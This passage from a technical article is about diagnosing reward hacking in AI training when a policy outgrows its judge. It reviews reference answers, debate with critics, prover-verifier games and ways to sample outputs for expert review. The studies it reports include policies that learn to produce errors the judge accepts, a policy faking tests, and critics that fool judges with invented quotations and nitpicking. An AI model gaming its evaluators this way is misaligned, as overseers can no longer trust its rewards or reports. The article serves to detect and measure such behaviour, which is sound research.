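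The labels in that task were coin flips, so no honest method can expect more than 50% accuracy on new data. But luck can produce a higher score on a small test. In the smallest version, which has about 20 public test cases, a random guesser gets at least 12 right a quarter of the time. Trying many models and keeping the best makes a high score even more likely.

Impossible programming tasks mostly reveal deliberate workarounds, but hacking doesn't have to be deliberate. In Zhou's arithmetic runs, the judge accepted tidy solutions that got the arithmetic wrong. When an AI judge supplies the reward, a closer equivalent would be to ask the policy to prove statements the team knows are false. Every proof is then wrong, so the share the judge accepts is its false positive rate on the policy's current output. If that rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, the policy is getting better at producing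 errors that the judge accepts. This test can't reveal a missed gain, because it contains no correct work for a judge to reject.

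## Can weaker judges be helped to recognise better work?

If a held-out judge rejects good work because the judge can't follow it, the right help should change the verdict. A team can give the judge a reference answer, a critique or a clearer version of the solution, and have it mark the disputed outputs again. If the judge now accepts many of them, it becomes more likely that they contain a genuine gain that the judge missed, while reward hacking becomes more likely if the help shows the judge specific flaws.

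However, a judge can also change its verdict because it was merely persuaded, and a policy that has learned to sound convincing would benefit from any extra chance to explain its answers. The team therefore has to give the judge the same help on answers whose correctness is already known, including some with planted errors, and measure how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

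Take the 48 disputed outputs from the first section's invented run, and suppose that the judge accepts 30 of them after receiving help. On the known answers, the assisted judge accepts 85% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If $x$ of the 48 are correct, then

$$0.85x+0.10\,(48-x)=30,$$

which gives about 34 correct outputs, with a standard error of about 3. Now suppose the help was only a persuasive argument, and the assisted judge accepts 85% of correct answers but also 60% of wrong ones. The same 30 acceptances then point to about 5 correct outputs, with a standard error of about 13, so the team has learned very little.

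This works only if the answers whose correctness is known resemble the disputed ones. A solution with one number changed at random is probably easier to reject than one with an error that survived training. The best answers to use are those that the policy wrote, the training judge accepted, and the held-out judge rejected without help.

### Reference answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much seeing a correct answer helps a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 answers by six models. Five of those models then marked the same answers with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

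The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it marked one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

On questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, all five judges were close to chance without a reference (0.03 to 0.18) and much better with a human-written one (0.56 to 0.81). Averaged over the judges, the reference reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it did more than make them more willing to accept answers. A good reference can also make up for a judge's smaller size. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters sometimes judged better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one.

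When Krumdick and colleagues edited the human-written reference answers to reach false conclusions, however, the judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A team that retests its judge with a faulty reference could therefore create the false alarm it was trying to rule out. Faulty references also occur in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

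A model can write the reference, but someone should check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges given its verified answers as references had an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference.

A program can compare a single-number answer with the key without an assisted judge. References are most useful for long answers, where the judge has to work out whether two different explanations agree. They are also slow to produce, as each of the finance questions took about an hour to write, clean and verify along with its answer.

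### Solving first, tools and longer exchanges

Having the judge solve the problem first requires far fewer resources, but it can backfire when the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou found this on programming tasks. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers, using its own solution as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. None of the other four judges improved on the questions they had got wrong either. When the judges marked single answers to questions they had got wrong, the results were mixed, but no judge's kappa exceeded 0.23.

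Tools can do more because they can give the judge information it lacks. If a judge runs a disputed program on new inputs, it may find a bug it would have missed by reading the code, and the program's output doesn't depend on how persuasive its explanation is. But the judge still has to choose inputs that would expose a bug and know what the program should return.

A judge can also question the policy over several rounds, but longer exchanges help only if the judge can assess the individual steps. In the theory of interactive proofs, a prover that knows the answer tries to convince a verifier that can check only small steps, and under the right conditions the verifier's errors shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. But *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that the verifier's verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, because it lacked the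 knowledge to check even the individual steps.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach changes the solutions instead of the judge. In a prover-verifier game, a helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes convincing wrong ones, and a smaller verifier learns to tell them apart using known answers. The provers then train against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. Researchers first used such games for yes/no questions in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues extended them to mathematical reasoning in 2024.

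The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the verifier accepts all of the helpful prover's correct solutions, a true positive rate of 100%. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. This is a much stronger requirement than a false positive rate of zero on a fixed test set, because it covers errors that a policy has not yet discovered.

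Making solutions easier to check lowered their accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2024 model scored 60% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

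Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter model for the solver and the translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0%, its translated solutions 56.9%, and a model trained with the ordinary game only 22.3%. The last figure may exaggerate how much the ordinary game lowers scores, because that model couldn't reason before writing its proof. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

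A team could use a translator to run the rephrasing test on disputed outputs. Training a translator to be convincing is risky, so the team should also translate known wrong answers and count how many the judge accepts. Kim and Lee's faithfulness test compares only final answers, so the team can't use a translation to judge the policy's own proofs.

### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more directly whether critics help weak judges. A stronger model solved programming problems or abstract grid puzzles, and a weaker one judged the solutions. In one version, called consultancy, the stronger model also argued for its own answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model read the answer, decided whether it agreed and argued for that view. Neither version required a model to defend a position it considered false.

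The measure was macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
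| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the consultancy runs, which tested persuasion alone, the stronger model's explanations helped judges recognise correct answers to the puzzles but also made them accept more wrong ones. On the programming problems, consultancy still did worse than debate even with a second consultant, so the critic's benefit there didn't come only from extra computation.

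In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while the judge rejected roughly the same share of correct answers. The critic did this by giving the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. A critic is therefore better at exposing hacking than at revealing missed gains. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. It tended to reject correct answers when it saw them without any argument, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more correct answers.

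Elasky and colleagues say the two failures happened because the pairings didn't meet two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers say that the judge has to be above a capability threshold. That threshold can't simply be the share of problems a judge solves, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its (much harder) puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and didn't. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only five pairings.

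The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. Rebuttals after the first critique made little difference in the successful pairings, where judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the first critique.

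### Training a policy against a critic

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the mathematics runs described earlier, in which a policy overtook its judge and then exploited it. The policy wrote both the solutions and the critiques, with different instructions for each. Each critique's reward was the share of the judge's verdicts that went against the solution.

Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. These effects matter more than the two extra points for a team that has no labels to find the peak with.

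In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. This slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

A single critique helped the weakened judge, which couldn't reason at length, much less than it helped the standard judge. When the policy could answer the critique, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the standard judge with a critic. The rebuttal didn't give the standard judge a similar benefit. Allowing a rebuttal also didn't make the arguments more honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the policy replied with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details.

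The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to nitpick. Instructions to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the critic received more reward when the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues now think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

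They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained both sides of a debate about mathematics. In that work, the policy became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The judge can then miss a real gain, because the solutions improve while it becomes less able to recognise good ones.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that task difficulty explains the difference. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems, and most of the solutions were easy to judge, so neither the policy nor the critic had much left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and would be more likely to raise spurious objections. This explanation is plausible, but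 the projects also used different models and training methods, and nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues' critic still needed a word limit, so a hard task doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. But Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that a fixed critic was enough. Instead of training, its researchers sampled many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, which takes less compute.

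On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions. Selection from a fixed pool also can't produce a trick that the model would never have tried, so a trained critic may still be necessary against a policy that has discovered such a trick.

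Careful reward design may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a related debate game on long-text reasoning with checkable answers. They found that the incentives went wrong even when the rewards matched the theory's assumptions.

### Retesting the judge after a divergence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic improves training. After training, they keep only the policy's solution and discard the debate, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the solutions improve. A team that already has a divergence needs to know whether the disputed outputs are correct, and a critic that is useful in training may be harmful for this. The result of a retest is the judge's verdict, and a critic that has learned to win could persuade the judge to reject correct work, making a genuine gain look like reward hacking.

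Elasky and colleagues' experiment is closer to a retest, because they gave judges the same answers with and without a critic and counted both kinds of error. But the answers didn't come from a model trained to fool a judge. Their results suggest using a critic that spots wrong answers better than the judge does and hasn't been trained against that judge. A fixed critic may be adequate for a retest even if it is too weak for training, since the disputed outputs have already been produced and won't change in response to it.

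The critic should also be able to reason before it writes. Arcadia Alignment's critics couldn't. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

A one-sided defence of the disputed outputs is also worth trying, mainly because the judge's rejections are then stronger evidence than its acceptances. In the earlier example, persuasion led the judge to accept 85% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an output is correct by only 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4. A rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, because the judge found fault even after hearing the best case for the output.

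If a judge still rejects most of the known correct answers after being given help, its rejection of the disputed outputs is almost no evidence of hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to give such help, using known answers to reward it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution. It improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the same model for classifying solutions, it learned to do so accurately, so it could often tell which solutions were right but had trouble convincing the judge.

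## Which outputs should experts review, and how many?

If help doesn't make a judge reliable, a team has to ask experts, whose time is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists. But if the experts are accurate, about four reviews can distinguish a run that is nearly all reward hacking from one that is mostly genuine gains the judge missed. Measuring the proportion of each in a run takes closer to a hundred reviews.

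### Start with a random sample of disputed outputs

Reviewing a disputed output helps distinguish reward hacking from a missed gain much more than reviewing one that the held-out judge accepts. In the first section's invented run, at most 4 of the 48 disputed outputs are correct if the policy got worse, and at least 31 are correct if it improved, so finding a correct one multiplies the odds of a missed gain by about 8. Of the 45 outputs that the held-out judge accepts, 36 are correct if the policy got worse and 42 if it improved, so finding a correct one multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

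The sample has to be random, because someone who picks out the strangest outputs will find exploits in almost any run. It should also include only one answer per problem, since answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

Targeted checks are better than random ones for stopping hacking during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained policies on programming problems where a policy could fake the tests. Their algorithm compares several attempts at each problem, so it reinforces a hack most strongly when few of the other attempts pass. When they first checked the groups of attempts with few passes, and penalised the hacks they found, hacking fell to near zero. When they checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of attempts were still hacks late in training, and they used about twice as many checks. But problems that few attempts pass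 are probably harder, and accepted answers to them are more likely to be wrong, so a targeted sample would overestimate how often the policy hacks.

Unell and colleagues use other AI models to choose which outputs experts should review. They look for a small set on which the judge agrees with those models about as well as it does across all outputs. Estimating a judge's reliability this way took 32.5% fewer expert annotations than random selection. The method works only if the other models' scores are a reasonable stand-in for the experts' scores, which is doubtful when the policy may have become too capable for any of those models to judge.

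A team also has to decide which checkpoints to sample. In the successful cases that Wang and colleagues describe, an AI agent found when hacking began by surveying the whole run, identifying a suspicious pattern, and then narrowing down when it appeared. People could do the same by hand. A team that compares only the first and last checkpoints may learn that a shortcut exists, but not when it emerged.

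Experts should also read a smaller random sample of the outputs on which the judges agree. AI judges share many errors, so both may accept the same exploit or reject the same unfamiliar proof. If experts sample 30 outputs that both judges accepted and find all of them correct, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such outputs are wrong.

### A test that can stop after a few reviews

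Suppose a team decides in advance that hacking would mean 10% of the disputed outputs are correct, and a missed gain would mean 70%. Each correct output then multiplies the odds of a missed gain by 0.70/0.10 = 7, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.30/0.90 = 1/3. The team starts from even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. (Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test. The right place to stop depends on the costs of a false alarm and a miss.)

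Two correct outputs in a row give odds of 49 to 1 for a missed gain and end the test. Three wrong ones in a row give 27 to 1 for hacking. For the average length, it helps to use logarithms, because then each review adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A correct output adds ln 7 = 1.95, a wrong one subtracts ln 3 = 1.10, and the target is ln 19 = 2.94. The average movement per review towards the true explanation is

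$$0.7(1.95)-0.3(1.10)=1.03 \quad\text{for a missed gain,}$$
$$0.9(1.10)-0.1(1.95)=0.79 \quad\text{for hacking.}$$

Dividing 2.94 by these gives about 2.9 and 3.7 reviews. The exact averages are slightly higher because the odds usually overshoot the target. They are in the top row of this table, which also shows the effect of reviewers who mark some correct outputs as wrong and equally often mark wrong ones as correct:

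| Reviewers' error rate | A "correct" verdict multiplies the odds by | A "wrong" verdict divides them by | Average reviews, missed gain | Average reviews, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.9 | about 11 | about 11 |

The table assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If all the experts misunderstand the same method, more reviews will not correct the mistake.

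### Most runs are mixtures

The test assumes that one of the two percentages is right. If 40% of the disputed outputs are actually correct, the test still stops after about six reviews on average, with odds of at least 19 to 1 for one of the two explanations. Those odds favor a missed gain in about 56% of cases and hacking in the other 44%, so the team would be very confident of an answer that depended mostly on which outputs it happened to draw.

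Mixtures are probably common, since a policy can learn better algebra while also learning to write proofs that hide a gap. A quick test is therefore useful for spotting the extreme cases, but if the first few verdicts are mixed, the team should estimate the share of correct outputs instead. To get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs at most

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.10^2}\approx 96$$

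reviews. The invented run has only 48 disputed outputs, but another 200 problems would produce about 96 more at the same rate.

Even an accurate share doesn't show whether the policy improved, because it may already have been able to produce some of the correct disputed outputs. The team also needs to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose a larger test of the step-400 checkpoint has the same proportions as the first section's table, and experts review a random sample from each group:

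| Outputs | Share of all outputs | Experts find correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 42% | 21 of 24 |
| Disputed | 48% | 38 of 96 |
| Training judge rejects | 10% | 2 of 10 |

Weighting each group's result by the group's size gives an accuracy of about 58%, plus or minus about 8 points. Accuracy was 60% at step 200, so there is no sign that the policy improved, even though the training judge's acceptance rate rose from 70% to 90%. More than half of the remaining statistical uncertainty comes from the group of 24 outputs that both judges accepted, so experts should focus their next reviews on that group.

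For a mixed run, a team should report the share of disputed outputs that are correct, with its interval, and the change in overall accuracy since an earlier checkpoint. It should also break the results down by problem type and describe the exploits experts found. A report like this is more useful than a single label because the team may be able to remove an exploit without giving up the real improvement.

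### Sending only uncertain cases to an expert

Over a long run, a team may want a weak judge to settle the clear cases and experts to settle the others. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out the best rule for doing this when the weak judge's scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores can be read as probabilities, so 80% of the outputs that score 0.8, for example, are correct. The rule has two thresholds. It rejects outputs that score below the lower one, accepts those that score above the upper one, and sends those in between to the stronger check.

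The thresholds depend on the losses assigned to reviews and errors. Suppose the loss is 1 for an expert review, 10 for accepting a wrong output, and 5 for rejecting a correct one. Accepting an output with score $w$ has an expected loss of $10(1-w)$, and rejecting it has an expected loss of $5w$. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss for scores above 0.9, rejecting has the lowest for scores below 0.2, and expert review has the lowest in between.

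A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which outputs experts should review. If 60% of all outputs are correct, a judge could give every output a score of 0.6 and be perfectly calibrated, but experts would have to review everything. The score reduces expert review more when it is often close to 0 or 1. When Kiyani and colleagues applied an adaptive version of the rule to steps in Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 43.1% of the puzzles with 2.87 stronger checks per puzzle. It solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks when every step was checked, and 33.6% when only the judge's score was used. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the judge's scores were less often close to 0 or 1.

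A judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a calibrated score. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a judge to predict the results of rolling biased dice from written descriptions. The judge's confidence averaged 91% when it had no information about the bias, but 15% when it had detailed information and its predictions were almost exact. Because an arbitrary threshold gives no guarantee about errors among accepted verdicts, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a threshold with a controlled error rate and a web search before a case goes to a person.

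Deferring uncertain cases to another judge can work well on ordinary outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) keeps a fast judge's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the remaining comparisons to GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. It was less reliable on comparisons designed to mislead through style, which is worrying because a policy trained against a judge may produce that kind of output.

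### Why calibration fails when the policy outgrows the judge

Suppose that early in training, 10% of the outputs that score 0.1 are correct. With the costs above, rejecting one has an expected cost of 0.5, so reviewing it isn't worthwhile. The policy then learns a method that the judge can't follow, and 60% of the outputs that score 0.1 are now correct. Rejecting one now has an expected cost of 3, three times the cost of a review. But the rule still rejects them, so no expert sees them and the team doesn't discover its mistake.

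Exploits cause the opposite problem, because wrong outputs score 0.95 and pass without review. In both cases, the judge gives confident but wrong scores to the outputs that most need an expert.

A judge's calibration doesn't always break down during training. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, where the judge was much larger than the policy, the average calibration error over 25,600 of the policy's answers was about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 when the same model judged by choosing its next word in the usual way. But the judge was overconfident on problems the policy found hard, and the experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies.

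The best protection is to send experts a small random share of the confident cases as well. Kiyani and colleagues' adaptive rule does this and uses the results to adjust its thresholds. It can then keep false acceptances and false rejections near chosen limits over a long run without assuming that the score is calibrated. But these limits apply to all outputs together, so if 5% of the correct answers use a new method, the rule could reject all of them and still meet a 5% limit on false rejections. A team should therefore check disputed outputs separately, along with any group that looks new.

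### Combining expert labels with judge scores

A team that has a random sample of expert verdicts usually has judge scores for many more outputs. One way to combine them is to solve the first section's acceptance formula for accuracy:

$$\hat a=\frac{S-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. It needs the judge's current error rates, because outdated rates can give an estimate of 40% when the real accuracy is 80%, as in the invented run.

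Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw judge scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using one set of error rates for two checkpoints of a policy could likewise make a real gain look like a large loss.

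Prediction-powered inference avoids reusing old error rates. It starts with the judge's average score over all outputs, then adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's on the reviewed ones:

$$\hat a=\text{judge average}+\text{average of (expert}-\text{judge)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 45% of a very large set of outputs. Experts review 100 of them at random and find 80 correct, while the judge accepts 45 of the same 100. Adding this 35-point gap to the judge's 45% acceptance rate on the full set gives an estimate of 80% correct, even though the judge has become much too strict.

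The judge can still make this estimate less precise. With the error rates in this example, the standard error is about 5.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the experts' verdicts alone. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.24, which lowers the standard error to 3.8 points, barely better than ignoring the judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

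A team that wants to save expert time by reusing an old calibration can first test it on a few new outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrated a judge on one model's answers, then checked whether its average error was zero on four others. The calibration passed for three of them and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so this wasn't a test against human experts. A judge that overrates exploits as much as it underrates new methods would also have an average error of zero, so the test should also cover the disputed outputs separately.

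Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate accuracy and the judge's error rates together, using expert labels to rule out implausible error rates. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and doing this separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The reduction was largest when labels were scarce, but the method introduces some bias.

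### A weaker judge can't save many reviews

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many expert labels any such method can save. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the policy's outputs are, even unlimited judge scores help no more than doubling the number of expert labels would.

Judge scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, $\rho$ is the Matthews correlation coefficient from the third section.

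When the judge is better than chance, a short argument gives the limit. Let $u$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the share that the judge rejects, and $c$ the share that are both wrong and rejected. The judge's errors are the wrong outputs it accepts, $u-c$, and the correct ones it rejects, $r-c$. If it makes at least as many errors as the policy, then

$$(u-c)+(r-c)\ge u,\quad\text{so}\quad c\le \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

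In other words, at least half of the outputs that the judge rejects are correct. The covariance between an output being wrong and the judge rejecting it is $c-ur$. Because $c\le r/2$, this is at most $r(\tfrac12-u)$, and because $c\le u$, it is also at most $u(1-r)$. Its square is therefore at most the product of the two, which gives

$$\rho^2\le\frac{r(\tfrac12-u)\,u(1-r)}{u(1-u)\,r(1-r)}=\frac{\tfrac12-u}{1-u}\le\frac12.$$

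Substituting this into $1/(1-\rho^2)$ gives a limit of $2(1-u)$, or twice the policy's accuracy. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, each expert label is worth at most 1.6 labels. In the example above, the correlation is 0.30, so each label is worth about 1.1 labels.

The theorem assumes that the ground truth is yes-or-no, that outputs are chosen for review at random, and that the estimate is right on average. Dorner and colleagues extend it to graded judge scores for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor for yes-or-no judgments stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the policy.

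A judge can further reduce the number of expert reviews needed if checking an answer is much easier than solving the task, because the judge may then be right more often than the policy. Choosing outputs by group instead of uniformly can also help somewhat. The theorem concerns estimates of accuracy, so it doesn't rule out the quick test above, in which the team uses the judges' disagreement to choose which outputs to read.

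### When the experts can't follow the work either

The estimates so far assume that the experts' verdicts are always correct, but a policy may also surpass the experts. Suppose they accept only 20% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones because they can't follow most of the work. They would then reject an output with a probability of 93.5% under hacking and 84.5% under a missed gain. Three rejections in a row would multiply the odds of hacking by about 1.35, compared with 27 if the experts made no errors. A team should therefore measure its experts' error rates on problems with known answers that are about as difficult as the disputed ones.

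Reviews should be blind, because an expert who knows that a judge rejected an output, or that the team suspects hacking, may look harder for faults. The team can hide the judges' verdicts and mix outputs from the two checkpoints. The same people should also review both checkpoints at the same time, because another group of experts would produce different numbers, as *EuroExec* (2026) notes in its study of executive decisions.

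Experts also need enough time to work through an argument, test a program or consult a specialist. A team can check this by having the same experts review a few rejected outputs again, with several times as much time. If the experts now accept many of them, but still reject outputs known to be wrong when given the same extra time, the quick reviews were probably missing good work.

If experts still disagree, whether to collect more reviews depends on why they disagree. Lail separates uncertainty that more labels can reduce from genuine disagreement among people. On a set of language questions with 100 human labels each, choosing items by the reducible kind removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, for the same number of additional labels. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. If reviewers disagree because some of them couldn't follow a proof, a specialist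 may settle the matter, but if they understand an essay equally well and value different things, more reviews will only measure the split more precisely.

Experts won't be able to resolve some outputs, and leaving those out could hide a gain that the weaker judges missed. If experts find 30 of 96 disputed outputs correct and 48 wrong, and can't decide on 18, the share of correct outputs in the sample is between 31% and 50%. The team should report that range.

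For some tasks, the team can wait for an outcome, such as a lab result that confirms or refutes a predicted chemical reaction. But luck affects many outcomes. For example, a sound medical decision can still end badly. If luck makes one outcome in five misleading, an outcome is about as informative as a review by an expert who is wrong one time in five, and the team would need about eleven outcomes to complete the test.
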